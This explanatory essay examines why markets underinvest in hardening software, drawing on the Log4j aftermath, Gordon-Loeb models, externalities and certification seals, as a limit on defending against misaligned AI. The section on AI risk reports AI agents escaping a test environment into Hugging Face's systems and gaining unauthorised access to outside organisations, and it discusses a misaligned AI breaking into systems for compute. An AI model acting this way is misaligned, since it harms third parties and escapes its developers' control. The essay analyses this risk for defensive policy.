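# Market underinvestment in security as a limit on hardening the world's software and infrastructure

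## Hardening software across society, and the case that markets will not pay for it

Hardening means making a computer system more difficult to break into. Its owner can remove flaws from the software, replace old code with code that rules out whole classes of flaw, or limit what an intruder can reach once inside. Well-defended organisations have done this for decades. Civilization-wide hardening would extend it to most of the software and infrastructure a society depends on, including county hospitals, water companies and home routers as well as large banks.

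The idea has drawn more attention since AI systems became good at finding flaws. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at this. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed that year by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Attackers and defenders can both use such tools. If defenders find flaws first and repair them, flaws that attackers can exploit could become scarce. The objection from the economics of security is that those who could pay for the repairs often do not bear the losses from leaving flaws unrepaired, so the work can go undone even when it is cheap.

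### One flaw, from discovery to the last machine

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines where somebody installs it. Most of the work of hardening software is getting patches installed.

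Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their own activity. It is open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, traces its worst security flaw to July 2013, when a member of the community offered the project a feature for looking up data on other servers. The team accepted it, and nobody noticed that anyone who could get a chosen line of text into the log could make the server running Log4j fetch and run their own code.

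The flaw had existed for eight years when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately to the foundation on 24 November 2021. By 29 November the foundation's developers were reviewing a fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. Word of the flaw appeared on Chinese social media on 9 December, and Apache rushed out the patched version the next day. One company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was counting 400 attempted exploits a second. Researchers also found more flaws in the same component, so organisations that had installed the first patch had three more to install by the end of the month.

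The first patch for the Log4j flaw took sixteen days to write, but some organisations still have not installed it. Apache has no list of who uses Log4j, and the component is often part of a product that is itself built into another, so many organisations did not know they had it. One US federal department reported spending 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw on its own networks, roughly sixteen years of full-time work for one person. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

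Later counts support this, though they measure different things. Two years after the patch, the security firm Veracode examined 38,278 applications using some version of Log4j at 3,866 organisations, and ITPro's *Log4j* reports that 2.8% of them still had the original flaw. For late 2024, ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites another firm's figure of 12% of Java applications on vulnerable builds, perhaps based on a wider definition of "vulnerable". Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025 from the main download site for Java components, and that about 13% of those downloads contained the flaw. One automated build can download the same file repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many machines are affected. Still, a safe version had been available for free for almost four years. In Infosecurity Magazine's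 *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025), Sonatype distinguishes "unfixed risk", where nobody has repaired the flaw at its source, from "corrosive risk", where a repair exists but users do not adopt it, as is now the case with Log4j.

About a third of the applications in ITPro's account ran Log4j 1, an older branch of the software that its maintainers retired in 2015. Such end-of-life software no longer gets patches, so when researchers found a flaw in version 1.2 in December 2021, the remedy was to move to Log4j 2. That is a bigger job than installing a patch because programs built on the old version may need changes too.

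However, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j by mid-2022, and judged that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. It also warned that many organisations did not collect or report the relevant data, so exploitation may have been higher than it appeared.

Finding and patching a flaw like the one in Log4j now takes much less time. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a researcher at the security group Calif, working with an AI coding tool, found a critical flaw in Java itself in about an hour and for under $200. Oracle, which maintains Java, shipped a patch on the day Calif published. But organisations still had to find the affected software, as they did with Log4j. *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity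 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told them to search for affected copies of Java, including those bundled inside other companies' products.

### Who could do the work, and who could pay

A vendor supplies software and writes patches for it. A maintainer, often unpaid, reviews changes to a software project and releases new versions. An operator, such as a hospital or a ministry, runs the software and has to install their patches and new versions. Users depend on the operator's systems but can rarely inspect them, let alone repair them. Insurers cover part of an operator's losses in return for a premium, and can attach conditions to the coverage.

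The state plays several of these roles at once. During the Log4j response, CISA could order civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks, but could only advise everyone else. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. Anecdotal reports to the Cyber Safety Review Board suggest that this threat prompted a good deal of patching, which is weak evidence that incentives were part of the reason for the delay.

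The party that could prevent a loss is often not the one that suffers it. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the Log4j flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for one. Eight years later, thousands of organisations that had never paid the project anything bore the cost of the flaw. The volunteers would have gained very little by preventing that cost.

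### Why this matters to AI risk

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such an AI acted against its developers' wishes on any significant scale, it could use computing power, accounts, money, and perhaps control of physical infrastructure. It could get some of these by breaking into computer systems, where it would face whatever defences the owners had paid for, mostly with ordinary criminals in mind.

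A small example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on a benchmark in which an AI agent has to find and exploit software flaws. According to Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, the agent escaped the test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The think tank CNAS (2026) called the Hugging Face break-in a clear example of misalignment in the real world. The break-in was far less serious than an AI seeking power would be, but Hugging Face still had to rely on its own security against a danger that another company had created.

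Defences need to be broad as much as strong, because an intruder looking for computing power can choose a poorly defended target. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects AI-driven defence to benefit mainly a "security one percent" with the budget and maturity to use it, plus those protected by the big platforms. Industrial control systems, old hospital equipment, satellites and home routers mostly lack that protection. Healey thinks the flood of AI-found flaws could eventually lead to sounder software replacing the old, but he expects some very bad years first.

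### The hopeful claim and the objection to it

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the most confident version of the hopeful claim in *My response to AI 2027*. He is responding to a scenario where a superintelligent AI easily wipes out humanity, and he thinks it underrates what defenders could do with their own AI. He argues that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of bugs, but once such tools are generally available, developers can run them on every piece of code before release and leave no bugs for the attacker to find. In his view, the "endgame" of cybersecurity therefore strongly favours defence.

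Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argues in the Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Cybersecurity* that much of the code under critical infrastructure is decades old, and that rewriting it securely has cost too much to make business sense. She sees AI lowering that cost, but her hope for better security depends on government, large companies and investors also changing the economic incentives. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly says that AI may favour defenders over the longer term if investment and coordination continue, though attackers will probably gain in the near term. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also says that AI "will not automatically bolster defenders".

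Buterin concedes part of the objection. He expects bugs to survive in components that are not critical to security, because people will use the gains from better tools to add features or cut budgets. He considers this harmless because it would not apply to the systems that keep people alive. But Log4j, an ordinary logging tool, ended up in critical infrastructure and government systems, sometimes without their operators' knowledge. The people who decide how much care a component deserves may not be able to foresee which systems will depend on it.

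The objection also circulates in policy discussions. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) records, as a theme across several expert panels, that incentives and liability structures often favour letting risk build up over reducing it. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Firms buy less security than society would want, because part of the loss from a break-in falls on people who had no part in the spending decision. Economists call such a side effect an externality.
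2. Buyers, insurers and the experience of past losses do not correct this.
3. The law leaves much of the loss where it falls. In the United States, as Foreign Affairs has it in Easterly's essay, no enforceable baseline standard says what protections software must have, and vendors rarely face liability for security failures.
4. Much shared code has no paying owner. Everyone can use it for free, so few people fund its upkeep.
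5. AI does not cheapen every step of the work. The National Academies note that patching and coordinating a response are more difficult to compress than an attacker's tasks, because they involve many teams and a careless change can do damage of its own.
6. Regulation and public money will not close the gap in time, which here means before AI systems that could exploit it.

Therefore hardening falls short, even with the tools to do it at hand.

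The argument depends most on the fifth and sixth premises. If the fifth were false, and AI could find and fix vulnerabilities and test and install the patches at almost no cost, the first four would matter much less, because even an owner with little at stake will accept a repair that costs almost nothing. If the sixth were false, society would still harden its software, through legal requirements or public funding, even if the first four were all true.

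Recent events give some reason to doubt the first two premises as well, because firms have been spending on security. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. *'Nobody's Ready'*, Holmes's report on a corporate spending spree, opens with the head of the software start-up Atomicwork telling his roughly 30 engineers to drop everything for security in October 2026, a month that also brought critical flaws in the web language PHP. These cases show that firms do not ignore security, but they are consistent with the first premise, which concerns how much firms spend compared with everyone's losses. A bank can raise its budget sharply and still spend only what its own potential losses justify. The spending also came after the alarm, from companies that could afford it.

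### Insecure, underinvested, or short of something else

A system can be insecure without anyone having spent too little on it. Suppose a repair costs $1,000 and would prevent $600 of expected losses, counting everyone's. It makes sense to leave the flaw alone. If the repair would instead prevent $3,000 of losses, of which only $500 would fall on the owner, the owner would still decline, and society would be $2,000 worse off. The system stays insecure in both cases, but only the second is underinvestment. A count of unpatched machines therefore cannot establish the first premise by itself. Some of those 40 million flawed Log4j downloads, for example, may have gone into programs that no attacker can reach.

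Misaligned AI could cause an enormous loss, almost none of which would fall on any single system owner. This possibility widens the gap between what owners would choose to spend on security and what would be best for everyone. Even the best level of spending might not keep a very capable AI out.

Hardening software may be limited by shortages of skill and coordination as well as money. The developers of Log4j told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have caught their flaw; finding it required a person who understood the feature's dangers. Some organisations already had software bills of materials, which list a program's components, but none of the groups the Board consulted reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers, problems that a single firm could not have fixed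 alone, even with a larger budget.

Time to fix flaws has become scarcer. Aspen Digital reports that several maintainers of open-source projects asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of new flaws because they could not design fixes fast enough. Hurried patching is also risky. Hendrix and Faler link it to a run of outages in November 2026, at Microsoft and the US aviation regulator among others, though the timing of the outages is weak evidence of a common cause. Some of these shortages result from earlier underspending. An organisation could not have bought a complete inventory of its software at any price over the weekend after the Log4j disclosure, but a modest sum spent in the years before might have paid for one.

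## Why a firm spends less on security than society would want

Economists became interested in computer security around 2000, partly because of fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud, while American banks suffered much less.

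Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, concluded that problems are likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) write that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. They compare insecure machines on the internet to air pollution, because the owners do not bear the full consequences of connecting them. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer user might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

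The cash machines are an awkward example for the first premise, though, because the British banks spent more on security than the American ones, but spent it badly. Anderson and Moore suggest that bank staff became lazy because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. Poor incentives can lead to waste as well as to small budgets. Economists have mostly modelled a firm's security budget, even though it is an imperfect guide to how well the firm protects anyone.

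### What a firm would choose for itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the model that much later work starts from. A firm has some information to protect. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further security, and let L be the firm's loss from a successful attack, already scaled down by the chance that anyone attacks at all. With no extra spending, the firm expects to lose vL. If it spends z dollars, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z,v). The firm then chooses z to make this total as small as possible:

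S(z,v)L + z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar of security spending lowers the chance of a break-in, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite amount brings it to zero. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, −S′(z,v)L = 1, where S′ is the rate at which S changes as z rises.

How much spending this implies depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb worked out the answer for two families of function:

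- S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α is positive and β is at least 1
- S = v^(αz + 1), where α is positive

The constants α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. In both families, the firm's best level of spending is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL. It is often much less, and with β = 1 it never exceeds 25%.

In the exponential family, very vulnerable information can also be so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company's plan to sell one of its business units. The plan can leak from so many places that guarding it may cost more than it saves.

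*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a practical guide to the model, notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% limit to a wide range of other functions. The limit isn't universal, because some functions that satisfy the same basic assumptions justify spending half of the expected loss. It can also fail when security has to be bought in large units. If a single $900,000 purchase would remove an expected loss of $1 million, the firm should buy it. Gordon and Loeb point out that their result depends on no new fixed costs. The first premise requires only that a perfectly rational firm can still leave a good deal of risk in place.

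### Adding the losses of outsiders

A worked example shows how losses to other people change the answer. Take the simple function S = v/(az + 1), with a = 0.0001, and suppose that the firm expects to lose $1 million if it spends nothing. Its total cost is then

1,000,000/(0.0001z + 1) + z

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = (√(a × vL) − 1)/a. Here a × vL is 100, so the firm should spend (10 − 1)/0.0001, or $90,000. This cuts the chance of a break-in to a tenth of what it was. The firm still expects to lose $100,000, so its total cost is $190,000. Spending another $10,000 would save it only about $9,100, so it stops. The $90,000 is the private optimum, the spending that minimises the firm's own total cost.

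Now suppose that a break-in costs outsiders three times what it costs the firm. These outsiders might be patients whose records leak, or businesses that lose a supplier for a week. With no spending on security, the expected loss to the firm and outsiders combined is $4 million. The firm's calculation has not changed, because it bears none of the extra $3 million. But spending the next $10,000, which would save the firm $9,100, would save the firm and outsiders combined about $36,400.

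Putting $4 million into the same formula gives (20 − 1)/0.0001, or $190,000. This is the social optimum, the spending that minimises everyone's combined costs and losses. If the firm spends its preferred $90,000, society's total cost is $490,000, which includes $400,000 of remaining expected losses. If the firm spends $190,000, the total falls to $390,000.

The firm has no reason to make this change on its own. Its total cost would rise by $50,000, from $190,000 to $240,000, while outsiders would be $150,000 better off. The firm in this example knows the risk exactly and makes the right decision for its owners, so its choice isn't due to ignorance or short-sightedness.

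In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include such external losses. They used the same mathematics but counted everyone's losses instead of only the firm's, so the ceiling on worthwhile spending rises by about 37% of the expected external loss. The best amount to spend can rise by much less. In the example, it rises by only $100,000, while the ceiling rises by about $1.1 million.

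Security spending can also hurt outsiders by diverting attacks to them. Farrow and Szanton (2016) allow for this in their extension of the model in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*. If better security at one online shop only sends attackers to another, part of the first shop's gain is the other's loss, and the first shop may even spend more than is best for everyone. The first premise is therefore most convincing for organisations such as hospitals and pipelines, whose failure harms the people who rely on them.

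### When one firm's security depends on another's

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies what happens when a firm's risk depends on what others do as well as on its own spending. It begins with airlines, where a bag that one carrier failed to screen can end up on another carrier's plane. Connected computer networks have the same problem.

Suppose two firms share a network connection and a break-in would cost either of them $500,000, a loss each can suffer only once. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct break-in, which it can eliminate by spending $80,000. But if its partner is unprotected, there is also a 30% chance that an intruder will come in through the partner, whatever the firm has spent.

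If the partner is protected, spending $80,000 saves the firm an expected $100,000 (20% of $500,000), so protection is worth buying. If the partner is unprotected, there is a 30% chance that the firm would have lost the $500,000 anyway, so protection saves only $70,000, which is less than it costs. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either both firms protect themselves and spend $80,000 each, or neither does and each expects to lose $220,000.

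The bad outcome becomes harder to escape as the number of firms grows. If a firm has nine unprotected partners, each with the same 30% chance of letting an intruder through, its own protection saves it only about $4,000. Kunreuther and Heal find the same all-or-nothing pattern for identical firms across a wide range of costs and risks. In some cases, the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms increases.

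Every firm would gain if they all invested in protection, even counting only its own costs and benefits, which makes this problem different from pollution. With two firms, a credible promise from one to protect itself is enough to make protection worthwhile for the other, and they could write that promise into their contract. Ten firms that barely know each other would find such an agreement much harder to make.

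How much damage one careless participant can do depends on how everyone's efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, which Anderson and Moore illustrate with a medieval city. In the weakest-link case, each family guards its own stretch of wall, and the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. In the best-shot case, champions settle disputes in single combat, so only the best knight matters. In the total-effort case, the city fights a war of attrition, and the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's work.

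A small water utility can easily be a weakest link. If twenty utilities give the same contractor remote access to their pumps, and an intruder in one system can therefore reach the others, one utility that never changed its default password exposes all twenty, however careful the rest are. In Varian's model, the participant with the least to gain from security relative to its cost determines how secure the whole group is, and the others gain nothing by doing more. Adding members makes the group less reliable in this model. A large utility might protect its own customers best by paying for its smallest neighbour's security, though it would have to know that the neighbour was the weakest link.

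Securing a shared software library involves all three kinds of task. Writing the code is a weakest-link task, since the most careless programmer can introduce a flaw. Testing depends on total effort. Repair is closer to best shot, because one good patch can serve every user and many mediocre ones add little. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers.

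Testing also shows free riding most clearly. Suppose an hour of testing the library costs $150, and the first hour is worth $200 to one bank and $5 to each of 1,000 small firms. Only the bank pays. As the easy flaws run out, the bank's gain from another hour falls to $150 and the bank stops paying. If the small firms' gains have fallen in proportion, that next hour would still be worth $3,750 to them together, but none of them will pay $150 for a benefit of $3.75.

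### The level that would stop a misaligned AI

Even if firms spent the socially optimal amount on security, a capable misaligned AI might still get into their systems. Beyond that amount, more spending isn't worth the money, but the remaining risk can still be large.

Suppose that, in the worked example, an attack has a 50% chance of success if the firm spends nothing on security. The chance falls to 5% at the private optimum of $90,000 and to 2.5% at the social optimum of $190,000. A 2.5% chance may be acceptable for one firm facing an occasional criminal, but an AI looking for computing power may need to get into only one firm out of many. If it attacks 100 firms that each spend the social optimum, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. To hold that chance to 1%, each firm would have to spend about $50 million, more than 250 times the social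 optimum.

The social optimum should include the harm a misaligned AI could do, which would raise the optimal level of spending. But even if the expected loss with no spending were $1 billion per firm, the same formula would put optimal spending at about $3.2 million each, and the AI would still have roughly a 15% chance of getting into at least one of the hundred firms. These numbers are only illustrations. In reality many firms run the same software, so their defences would tend to fail together. This would make a first success less likely than the calculation suggests, but much more harmful.

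A more basic reason for caution is that Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume a firm that cares only about average costs, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million. This assumption is reasonable for a stolen customer list, but few people would accept it for a loss that society could not recover from. Gordon and Loeb note that a more cautious decision-maker would spend more.

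They also hold the threat fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, as the defender does. Defences can deter such an attacker by making a break-in unprofitable. This would work less well against an AI that wanted access for reasons other than resale and could make thousands of attempts cheaply. The same $190,000 might also buy less protection against a more skilful intruder, in which case the function S overstates the benefit of the spending.

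Anderson's 2001 paper uses a thought experiment to show how much software security can favor the attacker. In it, a large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year testing finds about one bug a year. A defender who spends 10 million hours finds far more, but probably not the attacker's. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs, which would give a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. His assumptions actually imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which favors the attacker even more.

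He also describes ways to overcome the attacker's advantage. A new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might remove half of the dangerous bugs at once. Developers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. Vitalik Buterin hopes that developers will use AI to find every bug before release. Finding nearly all of them would be enough to remove the attacker's advantage.

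Reaching the level of security needed to stop a misaligned AI may therefore not depend mainly on budgets. Some systems could reach it cheaply through a change of method. Others may be unable to reach it unless their owners stop using them; Gordon and Loeb's example of perfect security is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground. Raising spending from the private to the social optimum would still help, particularly if failed attempts alert the defenders. But even correcting the shortfall completely would not show that the resulting security could contain a capable AI.

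### Does an externality mean that the market has failed?

Some economists doubt that firms underinvest much in security. In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a Mercatus Center working paper, Dourado (2012) calls it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure from every externality. By his definition, a market has failed only if people did not make a trade that would have left at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

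His argument starts from the work of the economist Ronald Coase. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, and a fence would cost less than the damage, the two can agree to build one, whoever is legally responsible. The economist Steven Cheung asked beekeepers and apple growers about their arrangements and found that the growers routinely paid for pollination. Economists had used the two trades as a textbook example of market failure, assuming that bees pollinated the orchards and the orchards fed the bees without payment either way.

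In the worked example, moving to the social optimum costs the firm $50,000 and benefits outsiders by $150,000, so any payment between those two figures would leave both sides better off. If the outsiders are one large customer, it can demand better security in its contract and pay a higher price, but it is hard to imagine 10,000 people negotiating such a deal when each would gain $15.

Dourado responds that businesses find ways around the difficulty of bargaining. A bar owner, for example, sets one smoking rule and earns more by choosing the one that customers value most, so smokers and non-smokers don't have to negotiate with each other. A harbour that charges docking fees can profit from building a lighthouse, even though passing ships use the light for free. A large software platform is in a somewhat similar position, because it can spread the cost of security over a huge number of customers.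 Another Dourado paper, *Internet Security without Law*, describes informal rules among internet providers for preventing and punishing harm from malicious software. A 2024 article in the *Review of Austrian Economics* likewise argues that an externality need not mean market failure, and that entrepreneurs supply remedies.

Dourado and Brito, in *Is There a Market Failure in Cybersecurity?*, add that the owners of private networks know their own systems better than outsiders do and should have the greatest incentive to protect them. This is true, but an owner's incentive can be greater than anyone else's and still be too small, as it is for the firm in the worked example.

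Part of Dourado's case concerns what economists call inframarginal externalities. *Inducing failure* (2012), a blog post about his paper, argues that most people have enough personal interest in protecting their computers that they already do what is needed to protect others. Suppose that a $10,000 repair would prevent an expected loss of $1 million to a firm and $3 million to outsiders, and that no further spending would help either of them. The firm buys the repair to protect itself. It does not underinvest, because counting the benefit to outsiders would not change its decision.

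Much of the disagreement is over how much more spending would reduce risk once a firm has spent what serves its own interest. In Gordon and Loeb's model, another dollar always reduces the risk a little, so a firm that ignores outsiders' losses will spend too little. In Dourado's account, self-interest often leads a firm to spend enough that spending more would do little for anyone.

Whether self-interest is enough to make owners protect other people depends partly on whether the same measure protects both. Software that stops a virus from wiping a user's files may also stop it from spreading, and then self-interest is enough. It wasn't enough to prevent the Mirai attack of October 2016. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) describes how teenage hackers took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and similar devices and used them to disrupt large sections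 of the internet in North America. Changing the default passwords might have prevented the attack, but owners had little reason to do so because a webcam can keep working normally while it is used in an attack. The owners and victims were also strangers who could not have struck a deal. Internet providers' informal rules did not prevent the attack either, although one failure doesn't show that such rules are useless.

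The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline is harder to classify. It led to emergency declarations in 17 states, and Healey and colleagues point out that the costs reached people who were not direct customers. Yet Colonial had strong reasons of its own to keep its pipeline running. The public's loss was clearly an externality, but its size alone does not prove that Colonial would have spent more on security if it had been liable for the full loss.

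### How large the shortfall is

Nobody has measured well how much firms underinvest in security. Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complained that there was little research on the gap between the risks a business has its own reasons to reduce and the risks society would want it to reduce. Healey and colleagues, who quote him, find that the work on cyber market failures consists mostly of anecdotes and examples. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concludes only that externalities "may" lead to rational underinvestment, and that spillovers from critical infrastructure could be especially large.

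Powell (2005), in *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good?*, looked for evidence on whether firms underinvest in security in the financial services industry. The market is more likely to work well there because banks often lose money directly when thieves get in, so good security at banks would be only weak evidence that water companies are also well protected.

Damage totals are easier to find, but they don't measure underinvestment. Khalid, in *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage*, cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion for NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017 through an update to a popular accounting program and shut down companies far from its original targets in Ukraine. Khalid treats the attack as a case of a vendor rationally underinvesting in secure design. That is plausible, but showing it would require estimating the cost of a more secure design and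 how far it would have lowered the chance of the attack.

Farrow and Szanton use legal cases to estimate roughly how large external losses are and how far the legal system makes firms bear them. The method is limited because people sue only over losses they have noticed and can trace to somebody.

The share of losses that falls on outsiders makes a very large difference. Here is the worked example again, with everything else unchanged:

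| Outsiders' loss for each $1 the firm loses | Private optimum | Social optimum | Society's net saving from the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.10 | $90,000 | about $94,900 | about $240 |
| $3 | $90,000 | $190,000 | $100,000 |
| $99 | $90,000 | $990,000 | $8.1 million |

A firm's underinvestment is hardly worth a regulator's time when the external losses are small, but when they are very large, a decision that is sensible for the firm costs society millions. Dourado could therefore be right about an ordinary office network while the first premise holds for a pipeline or a water system. Healey and colleagues recommend that US agencies' chief economists study each critical sector separately. They think some sectors may already be overregulated, while water and wastewater may need both updated rules and federal money.

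## Whether buyers, insurers and losses correct the shortfall

The second premise is that pressure from customers, insurers and past losses is too weak to make up the shortfall in security. A firm that ignores outsiders' losses could still end up well protected if customers refused to buy insecure products or insurers charged careless firms more. Directors who have lived through one bad break-in may also pay to avoid another.

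### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Moore illustrates this in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* with a town where 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each are for sale alongside 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000.

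Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that secure software has the same problem. Suppose two booking programs look identical to clinics. The secure one is worth $200 per user to a clinic and costs its vendor $160 to supply, while the insecure one is worth $100 and costs $80. Clinics that could tell the difference would gain more from the secure program. But clinics that can't, and think either kind is equally likely, will pay at most $150, so the secure program's vendor loses at least $10 per user. Once that vendor stops selling it, clinics learn to expect insecure software and won't pay more than $100 per user for any booking program.

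Unlike the car owners, software vendors choose the quality of what they sell, so they are also tempted to lower it. If the secure program cost only $140, its vendor could sell it for $150 and make $10 per user, but would make $70 by skipping the security work. Anderson and Moore add that vendors often don't know how secure their own software is, so even an honest one may have no proof to offer.

Moore cautions that poor information doesn't necessarily mean that society spends too little on security. Buyers may instead spend plenty on products that don't work, while nobody buys the better defences. The lemons argument is therefore better evidence of misdirected spending than of small budgets.

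AI could make it easier for buyers to see how secure software is. Anderson and Moore discuss proposals for markets in newly found flaws, where the price of a flaw would indicate how difficult it was to find and so how secure the software was. At the time of their paper, two companies were already buying flaws but kept their prices secret. A large buyer can now run a similar test by having an AI model search a product for flaws before signing the contract. Holmes, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, reports that big companies have significantly raised their planned spending on models that detect vulnerabilities. A clinic with ten staff is unlikely to run such tests, though it would benefit if a big customer made the vendor fix the program for everyone.

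### Lock-in and the reward for shipping first

A buyer who knows a product is insecure may still keep it because switching is too expensive. Suppose a rival records system would save a hospital $100,000 a year in expected losses, but moving the records and retraining staff would cost $2 million. The switch would take twenty years to pay for itself. The hospital's current vendor can work this out too, so it has little fear of losing the hospital's business by neglecting security.

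Vendors therefore compete hardest before customers are locked in, when speed matters more than security. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, and many programs become more useful as more people use them, so the early leader often takes most of the market. A vendor that spends an extra year on security may lose the market to a rival. Anderson and Moore call the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

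A new platform, such as an operating system, also has to attract developers to write programs for it, and security checks get in their way. According to Anderson and Moore, the platform's owner typically starts with too little protection and leaves users to deal with the consequences. Once the platform is dominant, the owner may add more security than customers need and design it to make leaving difficult.

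### Labels and certificates

A trustworthy label would let buyers reward security without testing anything themselves. One early attempt was TRUSTe's privacy seal, which websites could display if they met the certifier's requirements and paid up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal behaved better than others.

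He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software visited websites automatically, gave each web form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 popular sites with the TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 popular sites without it. "Untrustworthy" includes sites that only sent large amounts of email, so the term is broader than "malicious".

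A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a shopper who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways.

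TRUSTe was paid by the companies it certified and relied heavily on their own descriptions of their practices. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its membership also seems to have got worse over time. Judged by their later behaviour, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006.

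TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. SiteAdvisor did penalise behaviour, such as bundling spyware, that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. But shoppers who took the seal as a general sign of safety would still have been misled.

Stricter checking may work better. BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal that investigated its applicants more closely, had 3 untrustworthy sites among 287, or about 1%. That advantage could be due to chance because the numbers are so small, and Edelman's estimate for sites with forms or downloads suggests the opposite. The checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

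Edelman cites a study of price-comparison sites by Michael Baye and John Morgan, who found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. This suggests that some shoppers will pay more for a sign of safety, but merchants can charge that premium for displaying the seal, whatever they did to get it. Asking people what they would pay for better protection is less reliable. Anderson and Moore describe work by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, who found that people express a strong preference for privacy in interviews but show a much weaker one in their behavior.

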